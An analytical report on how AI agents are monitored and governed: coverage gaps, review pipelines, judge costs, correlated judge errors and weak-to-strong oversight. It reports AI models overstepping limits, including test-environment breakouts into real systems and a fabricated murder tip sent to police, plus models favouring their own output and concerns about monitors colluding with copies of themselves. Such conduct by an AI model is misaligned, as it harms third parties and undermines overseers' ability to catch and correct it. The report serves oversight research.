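If OpenAI's figure of more than 99.9% measures traffic in trajectories, up to 10,000 sessions in every ten million could still go unseen. Whether that matters depends on how those sessions differ from the rest.

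Let *u* be the share of trajectories that the monitor does not see, and let *r* be how many times more often an unseen trajectory is harmful than a seen one. The share of all harmful trajectories that go unseen is

`u × r / (1 − u + u × r)`

With *u* at 0.1%, the result changes as follows.

| An unseen trajectory is harmful | Share of harmful trajectories unseen |
|---|---:|
| as often as a seen one | 0.1% |
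| 10 times as often | 1% |
| 100 times as often | 9% |
| 1,000 times as often | 50% |

Nobody can calculate *r* from monitoring data alone, because it depends on unmonitored activity. It is unlikely to be 1, because the circumstances that take an agent out of view, such as a custom set-up, disabled permission checks or an unlogged account, also tend to remove other protections. An *r* of 1,000 would be extreme, but 10 or 100 seems quite possible for agents that run without permission checks on sensitive systems.

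The formula also counts every harmful trajectory equally. A coding agent that spoils a test file and one that wipes a cluster both count once, although the second may do a thousand times as much harm. An average over tokens is also flawed because it gives most weight to agents that write a lot, while a sub-agent can delete hundreds of jobs with a single short command.

A better figure would give coverage separately for the agents that can do the most damage. A company that monitors 60% of its agents' activity overall, but 100% of the activity on systems that hold customer data or can move money, would be safer than one that monitors 99.9% overall and doesn't know where the remaining 0.1% runs. Anthropic's table is helpful because it shows which traffic gets little attention, even though its numbers look much worse than OpenAI's.

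### Measuring the whole process

Coverage is only the first of several points at which a harmful trajectory can slip through. After that, the monitor has to flag it, the later filters have to keep it, and a human reviewer has to recognise it as serious. The share of harmful trajectories that lead to action is therefore a product:

`covered × flagged × kept by the filters × escalated by a person`

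Each share after the first applies only to the trajectories that got through the step before. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the monitoring covers 95% of harmful trajectories, the monitor flags 90% of those, the filters keep 45%, and reviewers escalate 90%. Reviewers would then escalate about 35% of all harmful trajectories, even though the company could truthfully say that its monitor catches nine out of ten attacks.

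GovAI recommends that companies publish figures for every step, including coverage for each type of deployment and how long detection takes. It also recommends planting artificial attacks to measure how many reach a human reviewer and how many of those the reviewer escalates. OpenAI and Anthropic already use artificial attacks, but GovAI found that Anthropic published only how often its monitors flagged them, not how many passed the filters and reached a reviewer.

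Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic's second-stage filter cuts false alarms about 185-fold, but that in two cases it also discards most of the true positives. The filter may still be worth using. If it keeps 45% of true positives and one in 185 false alarms, the ratio of true positives to false alarms among the trajectories sent to reviewers rises about 83-fold. Reviewers who can read only 50 trajectories a week will then find far more real problems than they would without the filter. The filter is not worth using if the discarded true positives have something in common, because it would then remove the same kind of problem every week.

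Human reviewers can also dismiss true cases. When Anthropic reviewed its model training environments, it found that people had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in use longer than they should have. Reviewers of agents' work could make the same mistake, especially if most of what they read is harmless. Measuring the human step separately, as GovAI recommends, would reveal this.

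All these figures depend on whether the planted attacks resemble real ones. Auto mode did much better on invented leaks than on real overeager actions, so a monitor may also look better in tests than it is. GovAI's study mainly concerns an AI system that deliberately works against its developer, but most of the events companies find come from misunderstanding or excess zeal. A monitor trained to look for deliberate attacks could easily miss accidents, so the planted cases should also include ordinary ones, such as an agent deleting a job whose name resembles that of the intended one.

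Outsiders have had little chance to check any of this. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the misalignment section of Anthropic's Risk Report, but its reviewers worked from the report alone and describe their review as relatively lightweight (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). They could assess whether Anthropic's argument is coherent, but not whether Anthropic's monitors catch what they should.

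### Searching the records after a warning

The GovAI study is right to measure delay separately, as Anthropic's experience with its tests shows. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a sealed test environment, which prompted Anthropic to search its own records. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the search. The company first had an AI agent look through about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which Claude might have reached the internet. It found three cases in which a model had broken into real outside systems. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them.

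The search had missed a set of transcripts, which staff came across in August while collecting material for METR. In them, staff found a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan selected 9.2 million of them, about 2%, that showed signs of internet access, such as web addresses, for Claude to read. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

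No team of people could have read so much. A company that has kept records and learns of a new kind of failure can find out within weeks whether its own agents have done the same thing, but it has to know what to look for. The January break-in went unnoticed in the records for about seven months, until another company's announcement and then a request for documents led someone to it.

Ordinary monitoring missed these cases because it barely covered evaluations. Anthropic acknowledges that it watched some high-risk evaluations in real time but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. People probably assumed that an agent's actions in an evaluation had no consequences, but a wrong network setting made that false.

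On July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5 was working through a test that had it invent and carry out tasks on randomly chosen websites. On a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, it filled in the tip form with a made-up witness account and submitted it. Anthropic found the tip in its logs 72 days later, on September 28, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026).

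Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the model's instructions had forbidden purchases, new accounts and destructive submissions, but not forms in general. The case also fits poorly with Anthropic's list of what its monitors look for, which mentions deceiving the user, because the model deceived the police. A monitor that checked only whether the model had followed its user's instructions might not have flagged anything.

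The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that the police criticised Anthropic for taking two months to tell them about the tip. It did little harm only because it landed in spam. If a detective had read it in July, a review in September would have come too late to stop the police from wasting time on a false lead or questioning an innocent person who fit the story.

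### What late review is good for

Review after the event is most valuable when someone uses its findings to change what agents can do next. After the July incidents, Anthropic built a classifier that monitors tests as they run. If a model tries to break out of its environment or unexpectedly gains internet access, the classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. After the police tip, the company turned off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. At Google DeepMind, the study of a million coding tasks helped Shah and Flynn's colleagues build a live monitor for the company's Gemini Spark agent. The monitor can respond to problems such as unintended data deletion.

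Review after the event can also find patterns that no check on a single action could. Anthropic says it has seen attackers use a stolen account or access key to turn its models against the customer they stole it from. According to the security commentary, it caught several of these attacks only by comparing many requests over time. This is one reason it wants to keep data from its most capable models for 30 days. Customers who chose Anthropic because it would store nothing may reasonably object, since the stored requests could contain the information they wanted to protect.

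Review after the event doesn't help the person affected by the first incident. Faster review shortens the delay between an action and its review, and SecurityBrief New Zealand notes that OpenAI's monitor could eventually run quickly enough to check actions before they take effect. Until then, a company that relies on late review accepts that each new kind of mistake will probably happen at least once.

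Reversible actions can be undone only for a limited time. A company that keeps backups for 30 days can restore a deleted database on day 10 but not on day 72. Review therefore has to happen while repair is still possible, and the company has to know the review delay and the time limit for repair for each kind of action it allows without prior approval. If it cannot review a deletion before the backup expires, it should treat the deletion as permanent and require approval first.

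## What does it cost in computing, delay and human attention?

Requiring approval for an action adds a model call and a delay, and sometimes takes a person's time. OpenAI's snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions is a starting point for estimating how much. The reviewing agent judged 720 of them and refused 7. Codex found a safer way to continue after 4 of those refusals, so it stopped to ask the user only 3 times.

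Suppose a company runs 1,000 agents that each take 1,000 actions a day, in the same proportions.

| Each day | Number | A person's time at one minute each |
|---|---:|---:|
| All actions | 1,000,000 | 16,667 hours |
| Actions that need approval | 72,000 | 1,200 hours |
| Refusals | 700 | 12 hours |
| Stops for a person | 300 | 5 hours |

Approving all 72,000 requests by hand would take 150 people working eight-hour days. With the reviewing agent, people answer only 300 questions, one for every 240 requests. Trębacz and colleagues report a reduction of about 200 times in OpenAI's own use, but they warn that the ratios depend on how a company sets up its sandbox. If twice as many routine actions crossed the sandbox boundary, the number of reviews would double. In a forum post titled *What triggers codex-auto-review, why is its usage so high*, a Codex user complained that the reviewer accounted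 for far more turns than the models the team had chosen. OpenAI suggests allowing narrow commands in advance, such as the one that runs a project's tests.

Reviewing the 300 daily stops at one minute each would take five hours, less than one full-time job, but a minute is not long to decide about an unfamiliar action. At ten minutes each, the reviews would take 50 hours a day. If the agents run day and night, a stop comes every 4.8 minutes on average, so a central team would need more than two people on duty at all times. Codex instead sends each question to the agent's own user, who already knows the task. A programmer running ten of these agents would get about three questions a day.

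Claude Code's users have seen a smaller change. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an article published by Anthropic, reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. The two companies measure different things, and many Claude Code users had allowed common commands before auto mode arrived.

### Most blocks fall on harmless actions

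The fleet would send a million actions to the judge in about two weeks. Suppose one in 10,000 of them is harmful, and the judge has the 0.4% false-positive rate and 17% miss rate that Anthropic published for auto mode. The judge would block 83 of the 100 harmful actions. It would also block about 4,000 harmless ones, so only about 2% of its blocks would stop a harmful action.

| Share of judged actions that are harmful | Correct blocks | Misses | False blocks | Share of blocks that are right |
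|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 in 10,000 | 83 | 17 | 4,000 | 2% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 830 | 170 | 3,996 | 17% |
| 1 in 100 | 8,300 | 1,700 | 3,960 | 68% |

The general formula is

`share of blocks that are right = p(1 − m) / [p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f]`

where *p* is the share of judged actions that are harmful, *m* is the miss rate and *f* is the false-positive rate. When harm is rare, *f* matters most. For half the blocks to be right at one harmful action in 10,000, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 0.4% to about 0.008%. Catching every harmful action would only raise the share from 2.0% to 2.4%.

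OpenAI's figures fit this pattern. Its judge refused 0.9% of the requests that employees had approved, and about 1% of all requests in the snapshot. So most of the actions it refused were probably ones that an employee would have allowed.

The same arithmetic makes it hard to learn much from a count of blocks. At the software company Gusto, about 10% of one team's Claude Code sessions included a refusal, which Vorwerck presents as evidence that the judge is useful. But at a false-block rate of 0.4%, false blocks alone would produce that share if a session typically had about 26 judged actions, since 1 − 0.996²⁶ is about 10%. Someone would have to read a sample of the refusals to estimate how many were right.

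### A retry costs less than an interruption

A judge may be worth running even if 98% of its blocks are wrong. Anthropic points out that a false block in auto mode usually just makes the agent retry once. If a retry takes 30 seconds, 4,000 retries take about 33 hours of agent time over two weeks, or two minutes per agent. In the same two weeks, the judge stops 83 harmful actions.

If a person instead spent ten minutes reviewing each block, the company would need about 680 hours of staff time over the same two weeks, or more than eight hours for each harmful action found. The reviewer would see about 48 false alarms for every real case, and few people would stay alert under those conditions.

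Blocking and escalation therefore need different thresholds. Let *q* be the probability that a particular action is harmful, *H* the damage if it is, and *F* the cost of a false alarm. If the intervention reliably prevents the damage, it is worthwhile when

`q > F / (F + H)`

Suppose a harmful action takes 1,000 minutes to repair, and a retry is equivalent to half a minute of work. The judge should block any action with more than a 0.05% chance of being harmful. Asking a person a question that takes ten minutes is worthwhile only if that chance is above about 1%. If a deletion would take a hundred times as long to repair, both thresholds are about a hundred times lower, so a person should see it even when the risk looks small.

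Before auto mode came out, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro wrote a hook that relied much more heavily on people. A small model approved the routine 90% of actions and sent the rest to people over Slack. If the 1,000-agent fleet sent 10% of its 72,000 daily requests to people, they would receive 7,200 messages a day instead of 300. Most of the difference is because OpenAI's judge refuses only about 1% of requests, and the rest is because the agent often finds another way after a refusal.

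The threshold formula also assumes that the reviewer's judgement stays equally good however many actions are escalated. *Oversight Has a Capacity* tests this assumption in a simulation of 125 deliberately difficult actions, weighting the worst kind of miss 50 times as heavily as a false alarm. If the reviewer never tires, the best policy under this weighting is to escalate almost everything. In a second version, the reviewer is perfect for the first 25 cases, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further case, down to a floor of 20%. Escalating everything then lets 57% of dangerous actions through, compared with 42% when 64% of actions are escalated. The rate of decline is an assumption, so the result supports some limit on escalation but not the specific figure of 64%.

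### What the computing costs

The cost and delay of using a model judge depend mostly on how often it runs. *AgentBouncer* (Joos and Pradel, 2026) measured this for a system that checks an agent's system calls (a program's requests to the operating system, such as to open or delete a file). A single coding task required about 28,000 decisions. Preset rules settled 96.7% of them, and the system reused earlier verdicts for nearly all the rest, so the model judged only about eight. Each judgement cost $0.00048 and took 3.3 seconds. Sending every decision to the model would have cost about $13 and taken 25.5 hours per task.

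The few judgements left to the model mainly keep the agent useful. When Joos and Pradel removed the model and refused everything the rules did not allow, no attack succeeded, but the agent completed only 8% of its tasks. With the model, it completed 73%, and 10.6% of attacks succeeded. Reusing the model's verdicts carries a small risk, because an earlier approval can cover something the model never judged, which happened in 2 of the 36 successful attacks.

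At the same price and speed, the fleet's 72,000 reviews would cost about $35 a day, and each agent would spend about four minutes a day waiting. Judging all million actions would cost $480 a day, which is little compared with the cost of 1,200 hours of staff time, but each agent would wait 55 minutes a day. For many companies, delay will therefore limit coverage before computing costs do.

A judge that reads long transcripts costs more than this. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) gives a formula for a monitor's cost based on the tokens it reads and writes. The reading cost grows in proportion to the transcript's length if the monitor reads each new message once, but with the square of the length if it rereads the whole transcript at every step. For a transcript of 100 messages with 500 tokens each, the first method reads 50,000 tokens and the second about 2.5 million.

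Caching reduces the computation needed to process the same text again. The model's provider stores the processed form of the text and reuses it when the next request starts with the same text. According to Anthropic, the second stage in auto mode can reuse almost all of the first stage's processed input, because only the final instruction differs. Leaving tool results out of the judge's transcript also reduces the amount of text to process.

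The customer's contract determines who pays for the judge. On Enterprise plans and accounts billed through Anthropic's API, Anthropic counts separate judge calls as token usage. It is also moving the check into requests the production agent already makes, which removes the separate calls.

### What the delay does to an agent

According to Tallam, a typical agent action takes between 100 milliseconds and several seconds. A fixed rule takes microseconds, so it adds no noticeable delay. Issuing a short-lived credential takes tens of milliseconds, and a live check of the computer's security can take hundreds. A 3.3-second judgement would make a one-second action take more than four times as long. That hardly matters for a coding agent working overnight, but a customer waiting on the phone would notice the delay several times in one conversation.

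Stronger judges can be much slower. *StateMirror* (2026) tested three advanced models on spotting faulty tool calls, such as trying to open a file that does not exist. Their median times were between 14.5 and 17.7 seconds, and one model call took over 11 minutes. A set of fixed checks that looked in the project's files was more accurate and took a median of 1.5 milliseconds. One model used about ten times as many tokens as the other two but did no better than the better of those two. The study tested faulty actions rather than harmful ones, but in both cases a company shouldn't use a model to guess something that software can look up.

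Some harder questions justify a stronger judge, since OpenAI found that more powerful models recognise risk and intent better. Suppose a stronger judge costs half a cent more per action and cuts the miss rate from 17% to 10%. Over a million actions, 100 of them harmful, it would cost an extra $5,000 and stop seven more harmful actions, at about $700 each. That is worth paying to protect a customer database, but not to protect files that have a backup. Using the stronger judge only on actions that could do serious damage would keep most of the benefit for much less money.

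Other 2026 papers measured the total overhead of a defence on complete tasks. *ToolFence* (2026) uses fixed checks for calls that match an expected pattern and a model for exceptions. The paper compares it with CaMeL, a defence in which a model writes a restricted program for each task. Tool-Guard, from *Think Twice Before You Act* (2026), protects agents against tools with poisoned descriptions. Joos and Pradel also tested AgentSentinel, an earlier system that called a model about 64 times per task.

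| Defence | Time compared with no defence | Cost or tokens compared with no defence |
|---|---:|---:|
| ToolFence | 1.63 times | – |
| AgentBouncer | 1.79 times | 1.38 times (cost) |
| AgentSentinel | 4.56 times | 4.64 times (cost) |
| CaMeL | 12.95 times | – |
| Tool-Guard | – | 1.45 times (tokens) |

The tasks differed between papers, so the table cannot be used to rank all five systems. Within each paper's comparison, the system that used fixed checks first was much faster. AgentSentinel cost more than AgentBouncer but let through 34% of attacks, about three times as many. The percentage increase in cost depends on the price of the production agent. AgentBouncer added 38% to the cost of tasks that cost only about one cent each, and the same checks would add a far smaller percentage to the cost of an agent that runs on an expensive model.

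The average delay can be much shorter than the delay on the actions that matter. Agent-Sentry reports that its model takes 1.2 seconds per judgement but averages only 0.073 seconds per run, because few actions reach the model. The unusual actions that do reach it still wait the full 1.2 seconds. A company that has promised its customers a response time should therefore check the slowest cases as well as the average.

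### Where limited review should go

Some cases will still need a person or an expensive model, and there will rarely be enough of either. Azevedo (2026), in *Minimal Oversight*, offers a mathematical answer to how much work an organisation should delegate under review, and of which kinds. For each kind of task, σ is the share of the agent's results that are right before anyone corrects them, and α is the share of that work to delegate under review. The theory looks for the lowest total cost of oversight that still delivers enough correct work. It assumes that doubling α at any one kind of task costs four times as much, and that the cost is also higher where σ is close to 0 or 1. The solution is

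`α = k × σ × √(σ(1 − σ))`

where *k* is a constant large enough to meet the target. Each kind of task also has a ceiling on α, which rises with the agent's record.

| Share the agent gets right (σ) | Delegation under review, compared with the peak |
|---:|---:|
| 25% | 33% |
| 50% | 77% |
| 75% | 100% |
| 95% | 64% |
| 99% | 30% |

Under the formula, review is most useful when the agent is right 75% of the time. If an agent is usually wrong, reviewers redo most of its work, and if it is almost always right, they rarely find anything to correct. If the agent is equally good at every task, the formula gives the same answer for each one, so it has no advantage over spreading review evenly.

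The exact peak depends on the cost formula Azevedo chose, and the theory leaves out how much damage a mistake can do, which is a serious omission for governing agents. Suppose a $50,000 payment has a 1% chance of being wrong and takes five minutes to check, while a deletion on a test server has a 20% chance of being wrong, would cost $200 to repair and takes two minutes to check. Checking the payment prevents an expected $100 of damage per minute, compared with $20 for the deletion, even though the agent is much more reliable at payments. An organisation should rank cases by expected damage per minute of review and use the agent's record to estimate the probability of error.

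Azevedo's second result is more directly useful. It gives the smallest share of outputs that reviewers must check to reach a quality target *T*, if they catch a share *c* of the errors they see:

`minimum share reviewed = (T − σ) / [(1 − σ) × c]`

If an agent is right 55% of the time and reviewers catch 65% of the errors in the outputs they check, they must check at least 85% of outputs to reach a target of 80% accuracy. If they catch only half the errors, they would have to check 111% of outputs, which is impossible, so the company needs a better agent, better reviewers or easier tasks to meet the target.

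By the same formula, if one action in 1,000 is harmful, a judge that misses 17% of harmful actions must check 96% of all actions to cut that rate to one in 5,000. This assumes the judge checks actions without regard to risk. The judge alone can't cut the rate to one in 10,000, because it would miss 17% of harmful actions even if it checked everything. The remaining reduction would have to come from a sandbox or a second, different check.

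Azevedo also warns against using corrected results to decide how much review to drop. In one partly reconstructed software workflow, a component was right 62% of the time on its own and 90% after correction. A manager who saw only the 90% might cut the review that produced it. To avoid this, a company has to record both what the agent proposed and the final outcome.

Azevedo tested the theory mainly in simulations that share its assumptions. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (2026) tests a related method on both synthetic and real data. The method learns which tasks an AI predicts badly and gives them more of a shared pool of human checks. It matched the accuracy of spreading checks evenly with up to 22.7% fewer human answers in synthetic experiments, but only 4.5% fewer in a real survey with 68 tasks. The aim was to estimate survey results, so the savings for agent oversight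 could differ, but the smaller saving in the real survey is a reason not to expect too much from better allocation alone.

If the queue is still too long after sorting, the agents have to slow down. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum review load per person for each level of risk, and tracking how long requests wait and how long reviewers spend on each one. If the load exceeds the limit, the system should delay requests, pause low-priority agents or bring in more reviewers. In the fleet of 1,000 agents, pausing the 200 least urgent would cut the 300 daily questions to about 240, if those agents ask as often as the others.

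## Who checks the governing agent?

If 1,000 agents send a model 72,000 requests a day and only 300 go to people, the agents depend on the model for the other 71,700. Companies that need governing agents because they cannot trust AI agents to act alone also need a reason to trust the governing agents.

The regress objection is that any agent added as a check needs checking itself. A production agent needs watching because its underlying model can misread a request, obey an outsider's hidden instructions or pursue aims its developer did not intend. A governing agent runs on the same kind of model, often the same one, so it can fail in the same ways, and so could a third agent watching the second. Changing the model's size does not solve the problem, because a model as capable as the production agent is equally suspect and a weaker one may not understand what it is reading. Approval can make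 matters worse, because when two models share a mistake, the log shows an action that one proposed and the other approved, which looks the same as a correct action.

The danger in using one AI to supervise another is that both may miss the same harmful actions. If two checks each miss 17% of harmful actions and their mistakes are unrelated, together they miss only 17% of 17%, or about 3%. The combined rate is higher if they tend to miss the same actions. IXO World's *The "AI Overseeing AI" Trap*, a blog post from a company that sells a rival approach, argues that a supervising AI does not solve the problem of AI errors: "You have just squared it." But squaring an error rate lowers it, as the 17% example shows.

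The objection does show that no chain of AI agents can give certainty. A checker can still be useful if it catches many of the mistakes that others make. Researchers can measure how much the mistakes of different models overlap.

### How a governing agent differs

A governing agent has a narrower task than the agent it checks. Repairing a program may take hundreds of steps, while a judge answers one question about one step. Finding a fault can also be easier than hiding one. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) had some models hide a flaw in a program and others look for it. Even the strongest hiders did not do significantly better than 50% against the weakest inspectors, partly because the program still had to pass its tests. But the judge's question can still be hard. To decide whether a deletion fits a vague request, a judge has to understand the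 request at least as well as the agent does. On the 128 ambiguous tasks that Yang and colleagues used, the judges missed between 54% and 93% of the out-of-scope actions they reviewed.

A judge should also have no stake in finishing the work. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) showed ten models the same actions, either in a new conversation as material to assess or as something the model had already done earlier in the conversation. Models often rated an action as safer or more correct when it was presented as their own. In one setting, this made a model five times as likely to approve a code patch that followed planted instructions.

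The bias toward leniency was strongest when the model had produced the action itself, and extra reasoning did not reliably reduce it. Telling a model that it had written something had little effect. A judge that starts from a fresh conversation therefore avoids most of the problem, even if it is a copy of the production agent. The judges in Claude Code and Codex read a separate transcript, which is safer. Anthropic is now moving its check into requests the production agent already makes, so it should test whether the bias returns.

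Giving the judge different information from the agent also helps. Auto mode's judge never reads the web page that may have misled the agent, but it may then lack facts it needs, such as whose job the agent is about to cancel. Using facts from a source that neither model controls avoids this tradeoff. IXO World proposes comparing an agent's results with a shared record under fixed rules, such as one requiring two signatures for payments above $10,000. This works well for exact rules, but the record cannot show whether the user meant to pay a particular supplier.

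Finally, a company can limit a governing agent's powers. A judge that can only allow or refuse actions cannot delete a database itself. If it wrongly approves everything, the sandbox and fixed rules still apply, but people who trusted the judge have probably stopped watching the agents and given them longer and riskier jobs. A judge that refuses everything can bring work to a halt. Some commercial guardian agents can also change permissions, which makes them more dangerous if they fail. A sensible limit is to let a governing agent reduce another agent's access but never extend it, and to have ordinary software enforce this.

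### When two judges miss the same action

Suppose two judges check every action and either can block it. A harmful action then gets through only if both miss it. Let *m* be the share of harmful actions that each judge misses. If their misses are unrelated, they both miss *m*² of the actions. If they always miss the same ones, they both miss *m*. The correlation *r* measures where the pair falls between these two extremes, from 0 to 1:

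`both miss = m² + r × m(1 − m)`

The table uses the 17% miss rate that Anthropic measured for auto mode on real overeager actions.

| Correlation between misses | Both judges miss | Share of the first judge's misses that the second catches |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 2.9% | 83% |
| 0.25 | 6.4% | 62% |
| 0.39 | 8.4% | 51% |
| 0.5 | 10% | 42% |
| 1 | 17% | 0% |

The last column is (1 − *m*)(1 − *r*), so a second judge helps only if it is both accurate and different from the first.

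The second judge also blocks more harmless actions. If each judge blocks 0.4% of them, and these mistakes also have a correlation of 0.5, the pair blocks about 0.6%. Among a million actions, 100 of them harmful, adding the second judge would stop about seven more harmful actions and block about 2,000 more harmless ones.

The values 0.25 and 0.39 in the table come from measurements of language models, though not of governing agents. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, had pairs drawn from 15 models judge the same true and false claims. The correlation between their mistaken acceptances of false claims was about 0.25. The paper also gives the formula for judges with different miss rates:

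`both miss = m₁m₂ + r × √(m₁(1 − m₁) × m₂(1 − m₂))`

The 0.39 is an average from Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, where individual pairs ranged from 0.16 to 0.60. Kohli gave nine models from seven families 1,000 questions about whether one sentence supports or contradicts another. The majority answer of 100 people counted as correct. A standard formula converts the average correlation among *k* judges into a number of independent votes:

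`independent votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)`

For nine judges, this gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2. Even with unlimited judges, the result could not exceed 1/0.39, or about 2.6. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. On two other sets of questions, the best judge beat the panel. When all nine judges agreed, they were right 91% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of that quality would almost never have agreed on a wrong answer.

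A company could act on any single objection instead of taking a majority vote. At least one of the nine judges was right on 95% of the questions, but all nine were right on only 29%, so this rule would also produce many false alarms. People disagree about many of the questions, and judges should do better on obvious cases. Still, the result is a good reason not to treat nine approvals as nine independent pieces of evidence.

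Buying the second judge from another company helps less than one might expect. Gorbett and colleagues also tested simple classifiers that read a model's internal state instead of its answers. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. It ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so a buyer would do better to measure it for a specific pair than to rely on brand names.

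Models from different companies can also be very similar. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a Google model and a model from the company Writer that gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions both got wrong. The paper found no publicly stated connection between them.

### Judges that favour similar models

A judge may also be too lenient towards models that resemble it. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine models mark exam answers without an answer key. They measured how similar two models were by how much more often their answers agreed than their accuracy alone would predict. One judge from the Qwen family rated a small Qwen model 71% correct and a larger Llama model 67% correct, but on a multiple-choice version of the test, the Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.

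All nine judges gave higher marks to models similar to themselves, even after Goel and colleagues accounted for the models' accuracy. The remaining correlations between similarity and marks ranged from 0.35 to 0.65. The study does not prove that similarity causes the higher marks, and marking exam answers is a different job from approving actions.

Goel and colleagues compared 130 models and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* reports the same pattern. If the pattern continues, leading models will become less useful as checks on each other, even as they become more capable.

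*CAREBench* (2026), which tests how models handle child-safety risks, used Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 to judge whether replies were acceptable. Across 7,489 verdicts, the judges were modestly less likely to reject replies from their own model family, after adjusting for each judge's strictness and the quality of each model's replies. *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026) tested agents that handle customer complaints, and each of its four judges favoured its own family most, though GPT-5 did so only weakly.

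A judge's bias toward its own answers depends on the model and the kind of work. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), five of six judges favoured their own answers, but Claude Haiku 4.5 showed almost no such preference. An earlier study cited in that paper found that the same model strongly favoured its own programming answers and marked down its own medical ones. A company therefore has to test a judge on the kind of work the judge will review.

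Hiding the models' names does little to reduce bias. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compared how judges ranked medical answers with and without the names. Revealing the names reduced the bias slightly, by about 8%.

At the research group Epoch AI, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from the group's own work for *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, yet models preferred their own output to better human work. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) points out that some apparent favouritism may be justified because a model's own answer can be the better one, but that does not explain Epoch's results. A governing agent with the same bias might approve a poor repair by a copy of itself and object to an engineer's correction.

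### Can a weaker model oversee a stronger one?

Companies already use weaker models to oversee stronger ones. For example, Claude Code's default judge, Sonnet 5, may be reviewing the actions of the more capable Opus 5. This practice matters more as models improve, because there is no stronger model to oversee the newest one.

*Scalable oversight* is the general problem of supervising AI systems that may be more capable than their supervisors. In an encouraging early experiment, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues let people consult an unreliable chatbot while they answered hard questions (*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, 2022). These people did much better than either the chatbot alone or people without help.

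Engels and colleagues tried to measure how oversight changes as the gap in ability grows. They had models play four games in which a "Guard" tries to stop a "Houdini" from getting past it. From the results, they gave each model separate Guard and Houdini ratings on the Elo scale used in chess. If the two ratings are *G* and *H*, the Guard's chance of winning is

`1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))`

A Guard rated 400 points below its opponent would win one game in 11. Engels and colleagues then plotted these ratings against each model's general ability, taken from a public ranking, and fitted lines. The lines let them predict how a Guard would do against an opponent whose general rating was 400 points higher.

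| Game | The Guard's task | Predicted success |
|---|---|---:|
| Debate | Decide which of two arguing models is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the secret opponent in a group | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Find a flaw hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Keep a simulated AI from escaping | 9.4% |

The debate figure looks much better than the others, but a judge who tossed a coin would score 50%.

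The predictions allow for a chain of overseers, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted model for the next step. Every step has to succeed, so the success probabilities multiply. Ten steps that each succeed 95% of the time would all succeed only about 60% of the time. But smaller steps are easier, and in some of the theoretical cases, using several steps turned a likely failure into a likely success. When the game strongly favours the Houdini, a single step is best. Adding overseers can therefore sometimes help, but the mathematics does not support adding them without limit.

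These numbers are from 2025, describe older models, and assume that the fitted lines continue without levelling off. The Houdinis were models told to act as opponents, whereas most misbehaviour that companies find in real agents comes from misunderstanding or overeagerness. A real governing agent also has help from sandboxes and fixed rules. The low figures are therefore a warning about relying on a weaker model alone against a stronger one that is trying to deceive it, but they are much weaker evidence about ordinary mistakes. A judge may miss those because it lacks information rather than ability, as with the unstated rules in the tests by Yang and colleagues.

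Later work has tried to limit what an agent may do while it runs. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) combines methods that make agents cautious with a statistical technique that uses earlier cases to control the error rate, and it offers formal guarantees for agents that take a series of actions. Such guarantees usually depend on new cases resembling the earlier ones, so a company would have to recheck them after giving its agents a new model or new kinds of work.

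OpenAI monitors its internal coding agents with its strongest model. When the company described this in March 2026, a reader objected that a scheming model might not report a copy of itself. Marcus Williams, who works on the monitoring at OpenAI, agreed that collusion was a concern and that the company needed to measure it. But Williams thought the strongest models were still the best main monitors for now, partly because the misbehaviour OpenAI mostly saw was an obsession with completing the task or appearing to complete it. Williams also said that several monitors, including older models, check every trajectory.

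Adding older models as judges makes sense if their mistakes differ enough from the stronger model's to make up for being more frequent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a strong judge misses 10% of harmful actions. If a second strong judge has the same miss rate and the two judges' misses have a correlation of 0.6, then 6.4% of harmful actions get past both. If the second judge is instead an older model that misses 30%, but the correlation is only 0.2, about 5.7% get past both. A less accurate second judge can therefore sometimes catch more of what the first one misses. The older model may also raise more false alarms, which could cancel the advantage.

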